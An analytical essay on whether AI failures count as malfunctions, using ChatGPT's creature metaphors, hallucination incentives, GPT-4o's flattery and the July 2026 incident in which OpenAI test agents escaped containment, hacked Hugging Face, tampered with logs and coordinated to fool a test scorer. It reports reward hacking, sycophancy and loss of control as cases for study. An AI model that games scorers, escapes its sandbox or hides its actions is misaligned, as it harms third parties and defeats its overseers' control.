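Training sometimes rewards behaviour that people later complain about. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit in ChatGPT, which had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. A single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, but these mentions became more common from one model to the next.

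### How the habit spread

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching its GPT-5.1 model. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to look for them. They found that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 per cent. This didn't seem alarming, but GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and the company investigated again.

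One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, Nerdy, came with an instruction to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, which makes goblins about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The instruction explained only part of this, so OpenAI compared answers that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them.

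That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction. As training went on, creature words also became more frequent without the instruction, by nearly the same proportion. According to OpenAI, a habit learned in one setting can carry over to others, and a feedback loop can then strengthen it. Developers use some of a model's own answers as examples for further training. If some of those answers mention goblins, the model learns to mention them more often, and the new mentions may end up in the next set of examples. In the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

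OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward from training, and filtered out training examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the instruction forbids the model to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

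A goblin metaphor in an otherwise correct answer is at most a misfunction, since the chatbot still does its job, but with an unwanted side effect. A more serious case occurred a year earlier, in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

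In both cases, a reward encouraged behaviour its designers had not intended. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update by going back to the previous version. But the goblin metaphors had built up over several models, so going back far enough to remove them would have meant giving up other improvements.

### Selection of goblins and selection for goblins

On an intention theory, the goblin metaphors have no function, because OpenAI wanted playful language and nobody planned for creatures. A selected-effects theory seems to imply that they do have one, if creature words earned reward and the model now produces them for that reason.

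Whether they do depends on the distinction that the sieve illustrated in the previous section. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew it in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a toy whose holes sort balls by size when a child shakes it. Only the smallest balls, which are also the only green ones, fall to the bottom. There is selection *for* smallness, because size gets a ball through the holes, and a small ball painted red would still fall through. There is selection *of* green balls only because the smallest balls happen to be green.

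OpenAI describes the goblins in both ways. It writes that it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures, which would be selection for creature words. But its summary of the feedback loop says that playful style was rewarded and that some of the rewarded answers contained the tic. On that description, the goblins, like the green paint, merely accompanied the trait that was selected for.

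The figure of 76.2 per cent fits either description. OpenAI compared answers to the same task, but an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. A better test, equivalent to repainting a ball, would replace "goblin" with "nuisance", change nothing else, and score the answer again. If an answer that scored 8 still scores 8, the word added nothing, but if the score falls to 6, the word itself added two points.

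If the score stayed the same, a selected-effects theorist could say that the goblins have no function and merely accompany playfulness, as the hum accompanies a laptop's fan. If the score fell, the goblins' function on this theory would be to raise the score from one particular grader, whether or not they amuse readers, because that was the effect that mattered in training.

Biology has similar cases. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female wasps, and males that try to mate with them carry away pollen. The resemblance functions to attract males, although they don't benefit from it. By this reasoning, the goblin metaphors did what training had selected them for, and the fault lay in the grader, which was supposed to recognise playfulness. This is a persuasive way to accept the unintended function, because one of OpenAI's repairs was to the grader.

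A theorist can avoid the unintended function by appealing to Millikan's derived functions. OpenAI used the reward to get playful answers, so the model's derived function is to be playful when a user chooses Nerdy, and a goblin metaphor serves that function only if it is playful. This agrees with the intention theory, but it relies on what the developers wanted the reward to do, and the selected-effects theory was supposed to explain functions without intentions.

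Theorists who count only recent selection could also say that the function lapses once OpenAI removes the reward, leaving the goblins as a vestige. The feedback loop complicates this, because training a model on written examples pushes it to give every word in them a higher probability, including "goblin", whether or not the word improved the answer. But this is closer to copying than to selection. A scribe who copies a manuscript's spelling mistakes keeps them in circulation without giving them a function.

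If a theorist accepts that the function of the goblin metaphors is to impress the grader, then a copy of the model that lost the habit through damage to its weights would be malfunctioning by the standard of its training. Most users would be pleased. A malfunction can be welcome, as when a murderer's gun jams. The function a behaviour got from training can therefore conflict with the system's deployment function, and calling the behaviour a malfunction is ambiguous until one says which function it fails to serve.

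### Why language models guess

The conflict matters more when chatbots give confident false answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Part of their explanation concerns the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model which does this well will produce some errors even if everything in its training text is true. The proof compares producing statements with the simpler task of judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the kind of text the model trained on, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts it as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a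 probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then:

rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model produces statements above that threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. It is usually small after this stage of training, because if it were large, a simple adjustment could still lower the loss.

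Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model rejects them all. That is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half of the test, so its error rate on the test is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so the calibration gap is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model produces a wrong date 364 times out of 365, also about 0.997.

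For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can also estimate the error rate from the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, they expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

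A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text. The errors therefore result from this kind of training and aren't inevitable in machines that answer questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a database and a calculator and declined every question it couldn't look up or work out.

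Some false answers have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained everything it needed. A related model, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

Later training could teach a chatbot to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the most popular tests discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the better policy however small the chance.

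Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions, and each correct answer earns one point. The first declines the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 12 more right, and scores 72, although it has given its users 28 false answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a guess with a 30 per cent chance of success earns on average

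0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

and "I don't know" is better. The model that guessed would now score 72 − 84 = −12, while the one that declined would still score 60. In general, if test-makers want an answer only when the model's confidence is above *t*, the penalty should be *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75 per cent this comes to 3, although the paper misprints it as 2.

The arithmetic is correct, but it explains chatbots' behaviour only if developers train or choose their models to do well on such tests. Developers have commercial reasons to do so, because influential leaderboards rank models by their scores.

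### Which function a false answer fails

A language model may give a false answer without failing at predicting text. A forecaster who gives rain a 30 per cent chance has not failed if the day stays dry. Likewise, a model that gives each possible date a reasonable probability has not failed at prediction if a random draw from those probabilities produces the wrong date.

Guessing also functions properly as a way of scoring well. A wrong answer gets no points under right-or-wrong marking, so training that rewards high scores selects for right answers, in Sober's sense. Wrong answers come along because the same policy of guessing produces both. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) mentions a similar pattern in prey animals, which often react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm does far less harm than missing a real predator. The disposition to react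 benefits the animal even though the false alarms don't. A wrong answer on a test without penalties does even less harm than a false alarm, because it doesn't lower the score.

The only thing the false answer clearly fails to do is inform the user, and for that purpose it is worse than no answer. A user who reads "15 June" may send a birthday card in June, when "I don't know" would have left them free to look elsewhere.

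Even this verdict depends on how we describe the function. An honest "I don't know" is also a failure if the chatbot's function is to state people's birthdays, but it is a success if the function is to state them only when the chatbot has good grounds. The same choice arose with the vending machine, whose function might be to accept quarters or to accept *only* quarters. In DeepSeek-V3's case, the request settled which description applied, because the model was told to give a date only if it knew one. On Baker's definition, its answer was then a malfunction, provided that the makers intended the chatbot to follow such requests.

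Since every copy of the model guesses, the malfunction is also a design error. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of that error to the tests, which they call "misaligned". They are using the word in its broadest sense, because a test has no goals and can only fail to measure what people want.

Calling the chatbot misaligned in the narrow sense would require evidence that it was trying to do something other than inform the user. Three different dates in three attempts look more like random draws than a plan to deceive. Evidence about the model's internal activity would be more useful. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which it helped predict whether an answer was right. If the model has no internal sign of doubt, it resembles Christiano's assistant, who buys the wrong fruit out of ignorance. If it does, and training has taught it to state a date anyway, the failure is less like an honest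 mistake, though it still doesn't require a wish to mislead anyone.

### Whether chatbots have a function tied to truth

The case for "malfunction" assumes that a chatbot is supposed to give true answers. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, deny this. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who care about the truth enough to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about their aims, and "soft" otherwise. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and that this describes it better than lying or hallucinating.

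Their argument rests largely on how the program works. In a passage Willison (2024) quotes, they write that ChatGPT is "aimed at being convincing rather than accurate", because it is fundamentally designed to continue a text in a likely way. True sentences may be likelier than false ones, so the program may be right more often than by chance. In Sober's terms, this would be selection of true sentences but selection for likely ones. If ChatGPT's only function is to produce convincing text, then it succeeds when it produces a plausible falsehood.

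Hicks and colleagues also argue that such programs cannot be concerned with truth. They may well be right, but the programs could still have a function tied to truth. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but it is faulty if it reads five degrees too high. The claim about design matters more. It is accurate for the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much less so for the finished product, which companies offer and people use to get questions answered. An intention theorist can therefore say that chatbots are supposed to give true answers, whatever their training rewarded.

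Accounts also conflict over what the later training rewards. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* presents the same argument to general readers. It describes human trainers as judging whether the output is sensible speech, and concludes that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. But according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, people rank a model's answers by norms that typically include truthfulness, another program learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to produce answers that the program predicts people will rank highly.

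Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a model's proximate function is to predict the next piece of text, and that this serves its ultimate functions, which include producing factually correct statements. When the model confidently gives a false answer, it fails to perform an ultimate function that it got from its own training, so a selected-effects theorist can call the failure a malfunction without appealing to what users want. This holds even if the model isn't often right. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the idea to the model's internal states, some of which survive further training because they carry information that helps produce true answers.

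But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they catch six of ten false answers, the other four get the same reward as true answers, while a true answer that sounds wrong to them gets less. So the reward depends on what convinces the raters, which is close to what Hicks and colleagues said about ChatGPT's basic design.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that when a rater looks up an answer, its truth helps to cause the approval, whereas the green paint on Sober's balls has no effect on which balls are selected. The strength of their case therefore depends on how carefully answers are checked. It is strong for arithmetic, where a program can verify every answer, and weak for an obscure birthday that no rater looked up.

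Goldstein and Levinstein also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can sometimes give a model states that represent the world, without any later training. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could work out whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered this activity, the model predicted different moves. Tracking the true state of the board helps to predict the next legal move, so training on text could favour it. A model can't work out a birthday it has never read in a similar way, because other facts about a person don't determine the date.

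Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that the later training is too marginal to explain how a model's states can be about the world at all, as Coelho Mollo and Millière want it to. Most of what impresses people about language models comes from learning to predict text, and GPT-3 was already impressive without the later stage. Grindrod adds that a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, and would plausibly do it well.

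This objection is reasonable against a theory of meaning but weaker against a claim about function. A small final step can change what a thing is supposed to do. A factory might take hours to make a glass tube of coloured liquid and a minute to mark the scale on it, but the tube can't give a wrong temperature until it has the scale.

Grindrod prefers to explain the meaning of a chatbot's words through the language they belong to, partly by using Millikan's theory. Millikan holds that forms of language survive because of what they do for speakers and hearers, and that statements survive because they give hearers true beliefs often enough. A chatbot's false statement would then fail at what statements are for, whatever the chatbot's training had favoured. But the fault would be in the sentence and not necessarily in the machine, since a printing press that cleanly prints a false headline is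 working properly. A chatbot that people use to turn their own notes into prose is rather like the press. A chatbot that people use to look up the dose of a medicine is more like the thermometer, and it malfunctions when it invents a dose, even if guessing was the best way to pass its tests.

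## The break-in at Hugging Face: one event called misalignment, malfunction and defect

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills escaped an environment meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended them to do this. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

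"Malfunction" is much less obviously the right word for this break-in, which hundreds of agents carried on for days, than for a chatbot inventing a dose of medicine in a single answer.

### Security, alignment and malfunction

OpenAI at first described the break-in as a security matter. On the day the company disclosed it, its head, Sam Altman, wrote of "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said, "I think it's an alignment failure. I think it's a security failure", as quoted in Envisioning's glossary entry *Alignment Failure*. The interview took place on stage at Startup School 2026, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman: 3 months of work now takes 7 minutes*.

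In August OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page updated in September, explains that OpenAI first understood the event mainly as a security issue and later recognized that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

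*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also attributes the attack to "the AI system's malfunction during testing". An AI wrote that text, and the entry carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's views, so it is evidence of little more than how readily the word is used.

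Altman's two names are compatible because they apply to different things. The isolated environment's function was to keep the agents in, and it failed. The monitoring failed too. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. "Malfunction" fits both failures about as well as it fits a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire. If the engineers never planned for agents this capable, "design error" may be better, but neither term requires a judgment about the agents' goals.

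In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the event a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He blames lapses in ordinary engineering that let the agents tamper with the record of their own actions and left the traffic in and out of the test machines without proper monitoring. Haldar would closely examine the software around the model before considering an alignment explanation.

This is reasonable advice on what to repair first. A better enclosure would have stopped the agents from getting out, but the reason so many of them tried would still need explaining.

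### The agents' reasons

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated that question using about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 700 agents joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

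Early accounts gave a simpler motive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, for example, describes an AI that broke in because it thought the answer key might be there. Some agents did want solutions to particular tasks. But METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the required answers by cheating, and mistakenly feared that the scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

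A model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what produces its behaviour. But here hundreds of agents spent days acting as you would expect from their stated reasons, which is better evidence of a motive than any we have from the CoinRun agent.

Whether the motive makes the agents misaligned in Christiano's sense depends on what they thought OpenAI wanted. An agent that believed its operator wanted a passing mark by any means would resemble the assistant who buys the wrong fruit. But the agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate, which suggests they knew it was not allowed. This evidence would be stronger if they had been hiding from people, but they were worried about a scoring program.

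The agents' behaviour can be explained without malice. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means only that the agents greatly overstepped OpenAI's intentions, and not that they had come to want to do harm. The agents' aim of passing came from the task they had been given. Forlini classes the episode as an extended form of reward hacking, getting a reward by a method the trainers never intended. If training had reinforced passing by whatever means worked, a selected-effects theorist could say that the cheating served the function it got from training, as guessing does in a chatbot.

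### One category for wrong answers and loss of control

Five months before the break-in, an international group of more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. The first is malicious use, when somebody uses AI to commit fraud, attack computers or develop weapons. The second is malfunctions, when a system causes harm that nobody intended. The third is systemic risks, which come from the wide use of AI even when it works, such as people losing their jobs or relying on it too heavily for decisions.

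"Malfunctions" includes both unreliability, such as invented facts, faulty computer code and misleading advice, and the very different problem of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. Booth reports that observers consider the break-in the first real case of loss of control. By the Safety Report's demanding definition, it was at most a partial one, since OpenAI regained control.

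An advantage of the grouping is that investigators can classify an event as a malfunction once they know that no person intended the harm. They don't have to settle whether the system is an agent, on Butlin's theory or any other, so governments that disagree about whether AI systems have goals can still agree on the classification.

It also separates things that belong together. The Safety Report deals with cyberattacks under malicious use, but the attack on Hugging Face had no malicious user. A company needs much the same defences against such an attack whether it comes from a criminal or from a test gone wrong.

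The more serious cost is that progress affects the two kinds of malfunction differently. A more capable model usually gives fewer wrong answers, but it is also better at finding a way out of an enclosure. Using more copies has a similarly mixed effect. A majority vote among them can reduce wrong answers. But suppose that each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, and that one is enough to let the others through. With a single copy the risk is 0.1 per cent. With 1,200 independent copies it is

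1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70 per cent. A manager who knew only that both problems were "malfunctions" might reasonably expect the same remedy to help with each.

### Defects in American law

Courts have long had to classify product failures without attributing goals to the products. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential statement of the rules in the United States, recognises three kinds of defect.

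- **Manufacturing defect:** the product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. One kettle in a batch has a badly soldered element.
- **Design defect:** a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe. The Ford Pinto's petrol tank is the kind of case the rule is for.
- **Inadequate instructions or warnings:** reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe.

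The first two kinds roughly match the distinction between a faulty copy and a design error. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court explained that a manufacturing defect shows up when one compares a product either with the result its maker intended or with other, supposedly identical units. The two comparisons nearly always agree for a kettle, but they can give different results for a trained model, because every copy has the same weights and yet all of them may differ from what the developers intended. A lawyer could try to argue that the whole line has a manufacturing defect, but "design defect" seems the more natural description, because nothing went wrong in the copying.

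A person claiming a design defect under the *Restatement* has to point to a reasonable alternative design. A claimant could do this for the X-ray classifier, because the developers could have used training data with equal rates of pneumonia at each hospital. For a large model that cheats on tests, the claimant would have to show that some other way of training it would have prevented the cheating and left the model useful. Proposing a better enclosure would be far easier, so the rule tends to direct attention to the enclosure, as Haldar's advice does, whatever the deeper cause. California also lets claimants show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but few consumers have definite expectations about an experimental agent.

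Sometimes nobody can find the defect. In 1955, Helen Henningsen was driving a ten-day-old Plymouth when she heard a loud noise, the steering wheel spun in her hands, and the car hit a wall. The crash damaged the front so badly that no one could tell whether a part had been faulty. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1960 that a jury could still infer a defect from what happened.

Lawyers call this kind of inference the malfunction doctrine. Under the *Restatement*, a jury may infer that a product was defective when sold, without evidence of any specific defect, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes, such as misuse or later damage. A malfunction is thus evidence of a defect and not a fourth kind of defect.

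The doctrine seems well suited to neural networks, because an investigator may never find the equivalent of a broken steering rod. But it works best when everyone knows what a sound product does, as with new cars, which don't normally steer themselves into walls. Chatbots normally give some false answers, so one false answer is weak evidence that a particular chatbot is worse than it should be. There is too little experience with agents that break into other companies to say what such an event "ordinarily" results from.

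How far these rules apply to software is also uncertain. They developed around tangible goods, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed. The break-in fits the rules even less well, because nobody had bought the model mainly responsible, which was for research inside OpenAI.

### European rules on incidents and defects

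The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses two terms rather than choosing one. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

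Because of the word "or", a company cannot escape the definition by proving that its system worked as designed. If an employer's recruitment system unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, the breach of their rights meets the definition without proof that the system malfunctioned.

The definition rests instead on harm, so it may leave out events that cause little harm but are serious warnings. OpenAI describes the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models. The text in the OECD's monitor treats the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but its consequences were so limited that it is doubtful the disruption was "serious and irreversible". The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI's test was meant to be isolated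 from the real world, so lawyers could dispute whether the exemption still applied after the agents escaped.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements to December 2027 for many uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

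Compensation comes under a different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

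Under the new directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Unplanned behaviour is a difficult case for theories of function, because developers may have given it no function, but the law can still hold them liable for choosing to make a product that could acquire it.

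The directive has its own version of the malfunction doctrine. If a claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances caused the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle. A claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving a defect because the product is technically complex can also get a lighter burden of proof by showing that a defect is likely.

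Unlike an explosion, a plausible wrong diagnosis may not be obvious to anyone until much later. The people most likely to be harmed by the X-ray classifier's reliance on the hospital would therefore gain less from the first presumption than from the second. Neither would help Hugging Face, because the directive compensates only individuals.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that the suit describes the company as a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

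Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices and of deceiving the public. The suit alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

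The state can win on these claims by proving facts about the company, without proving that a product was defective. Bonta describes the models' behaviour at length, alleging that they "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and conceal what they have done. But the complaint is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested them "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) while promising that it took safety seriously.

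How far OpenAI is to blame may depend largely on what it could have expected. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and some of OpenAI's own findings help the state's case. OpenAI concluded that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and Forlini quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have led to a faster response. That is a stronger basis for blame than de Haas and Houkes found in typical software failures. But OpenAI made the admission with hindsight, and a signal that is obvious now may have been hard to pick out from thousands of others at the time.

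OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He wrote of "misaligned model activity" and said the company takes misalignment seriously. The word helps OpenAI, because misalignment sounds like an unsolved scientific problem, whereas missing safeguards sound like something a company should have installed. Both descriptions may be accurate. A company may still be liable for a problem that is common to its whole industry. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried radios. That was a negligence case, and a court may treat public nuisance differently.

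### Asking first whether a system works

The strongest argument for describing AI failures as malfunctions comes from a paper that predates the break-in, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst argue that many AI systems in use don't work, and that researchers, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. Debates about whether a system is ethical or reflects the right values often assume that it does what its sellers claim.

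Suppose a city uses a program to detect benefit fraud, and critics ask whether it treats ethnic groups equally. If nine out of ten of its accusations are false in every group, its makers could truthfully say that its accusations are equally accurate for all groups. The city would still accuse innocent people, and adjusting the program's values would not help. Someone has to ask whether the program can detect fraud at all.

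Raji and colleagues sort such failures into four groups. The earlier cases supply examples of most of them:

| Group | Kinds of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Judging from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal |
| Engineering failures | Faulty design; faulty implementation; missing safety features | An X-ray classifier trained on hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia |
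| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness; attacks; unanticipated interactions | A vision system that reads a stop sign with stickers on it as a yield sign |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | A company that advertises a score its customers will never get |

The taxonomy covers more than Baker's definition of malfunction. By that definition, a program sold as able to recognise criminals by their faces can't malfunction if the task is impossible, just as a perpetual motion machine can't. For Raji and colleagues, it is still a product that doesn't work, and whoever sells it has misled the buyer. They add that once people describe the problem as a product that fails, they can use laws on consumer protection, warranties and product liability without waiting for new laws on AI.

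Much of the Hugging Face case fits. The enclosure lacked safety features, and the agents interacted in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated. If Bonta is right about the company's promises, there was also a communication failure. The impossible task fits too, because the people who built the test suspected that a few of its problems had no solution, and according to Forlini, OpenAI's models reached the same conclusion before they cheated.

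### When the failure is competent

The test also failed at its purpose, which was to measure how well the models could exploit vulnerable software, because a score obtained by fooling the scorer does not measure that. But it would be odd to say that the agents didn't work, since they broke into a company that was not part of the test. OpenAI describes its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative", terms close to those it might use to advertise them.

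Calling the attack a malfunction leaves out part of the explanation. To explain why a kettle leaves the water cold, a repairer needs to know about the element, the wiring and the supply of electricity. When METR and Redwood explained why agents attacked Hugging Face, they also needed to know that the agents falsely believed the scorer would reject answers that came from cheating. Without that belief, most of the attack makes little sense, because the agents already had the answers. People explain one another's actions in the same way, by an aim and a mistaken belief about how to achieve it, but a burnt-out element has no aims or beliefs to describe.

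Forlini reports that 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22 per cent of the test. Difficulty alone would explain more wrong answers on those tasks, but not why agents that could not succeed honestly began to organise. According to Greenblatt, some even gave up their own attempts in order to gather information that would help the others. This behaviour is very different from the erratic errors that Hägele and colleagues measured.

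Still, competence does not rule out malfunction. An autopilot with a faulty compass may hold the wrong heading, correcting for every gust of wind, and a pilot would call it faulty. Similarly, the agents could have been pursuing the wrong goal because of a fault in how OpenAI trained them. On an intention theory, they failed to do what their makers wanted, and that failure can properly be called a malfunction.

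The two failures differ in what happens after a repair. If somebody replaces the autopilot's faulty compass, the autopilot will not look for another way to go off course. An agent that is trying to pass a test may well look for another route when engineers close the one it was using, and the next route may be harder to see. According to Forlini, OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable. Engineers who think of the break-in only as a malfunction will tend to fix the enclosure and run the test again. They are right to fix it, but they should also test whether the agents still try to get out.
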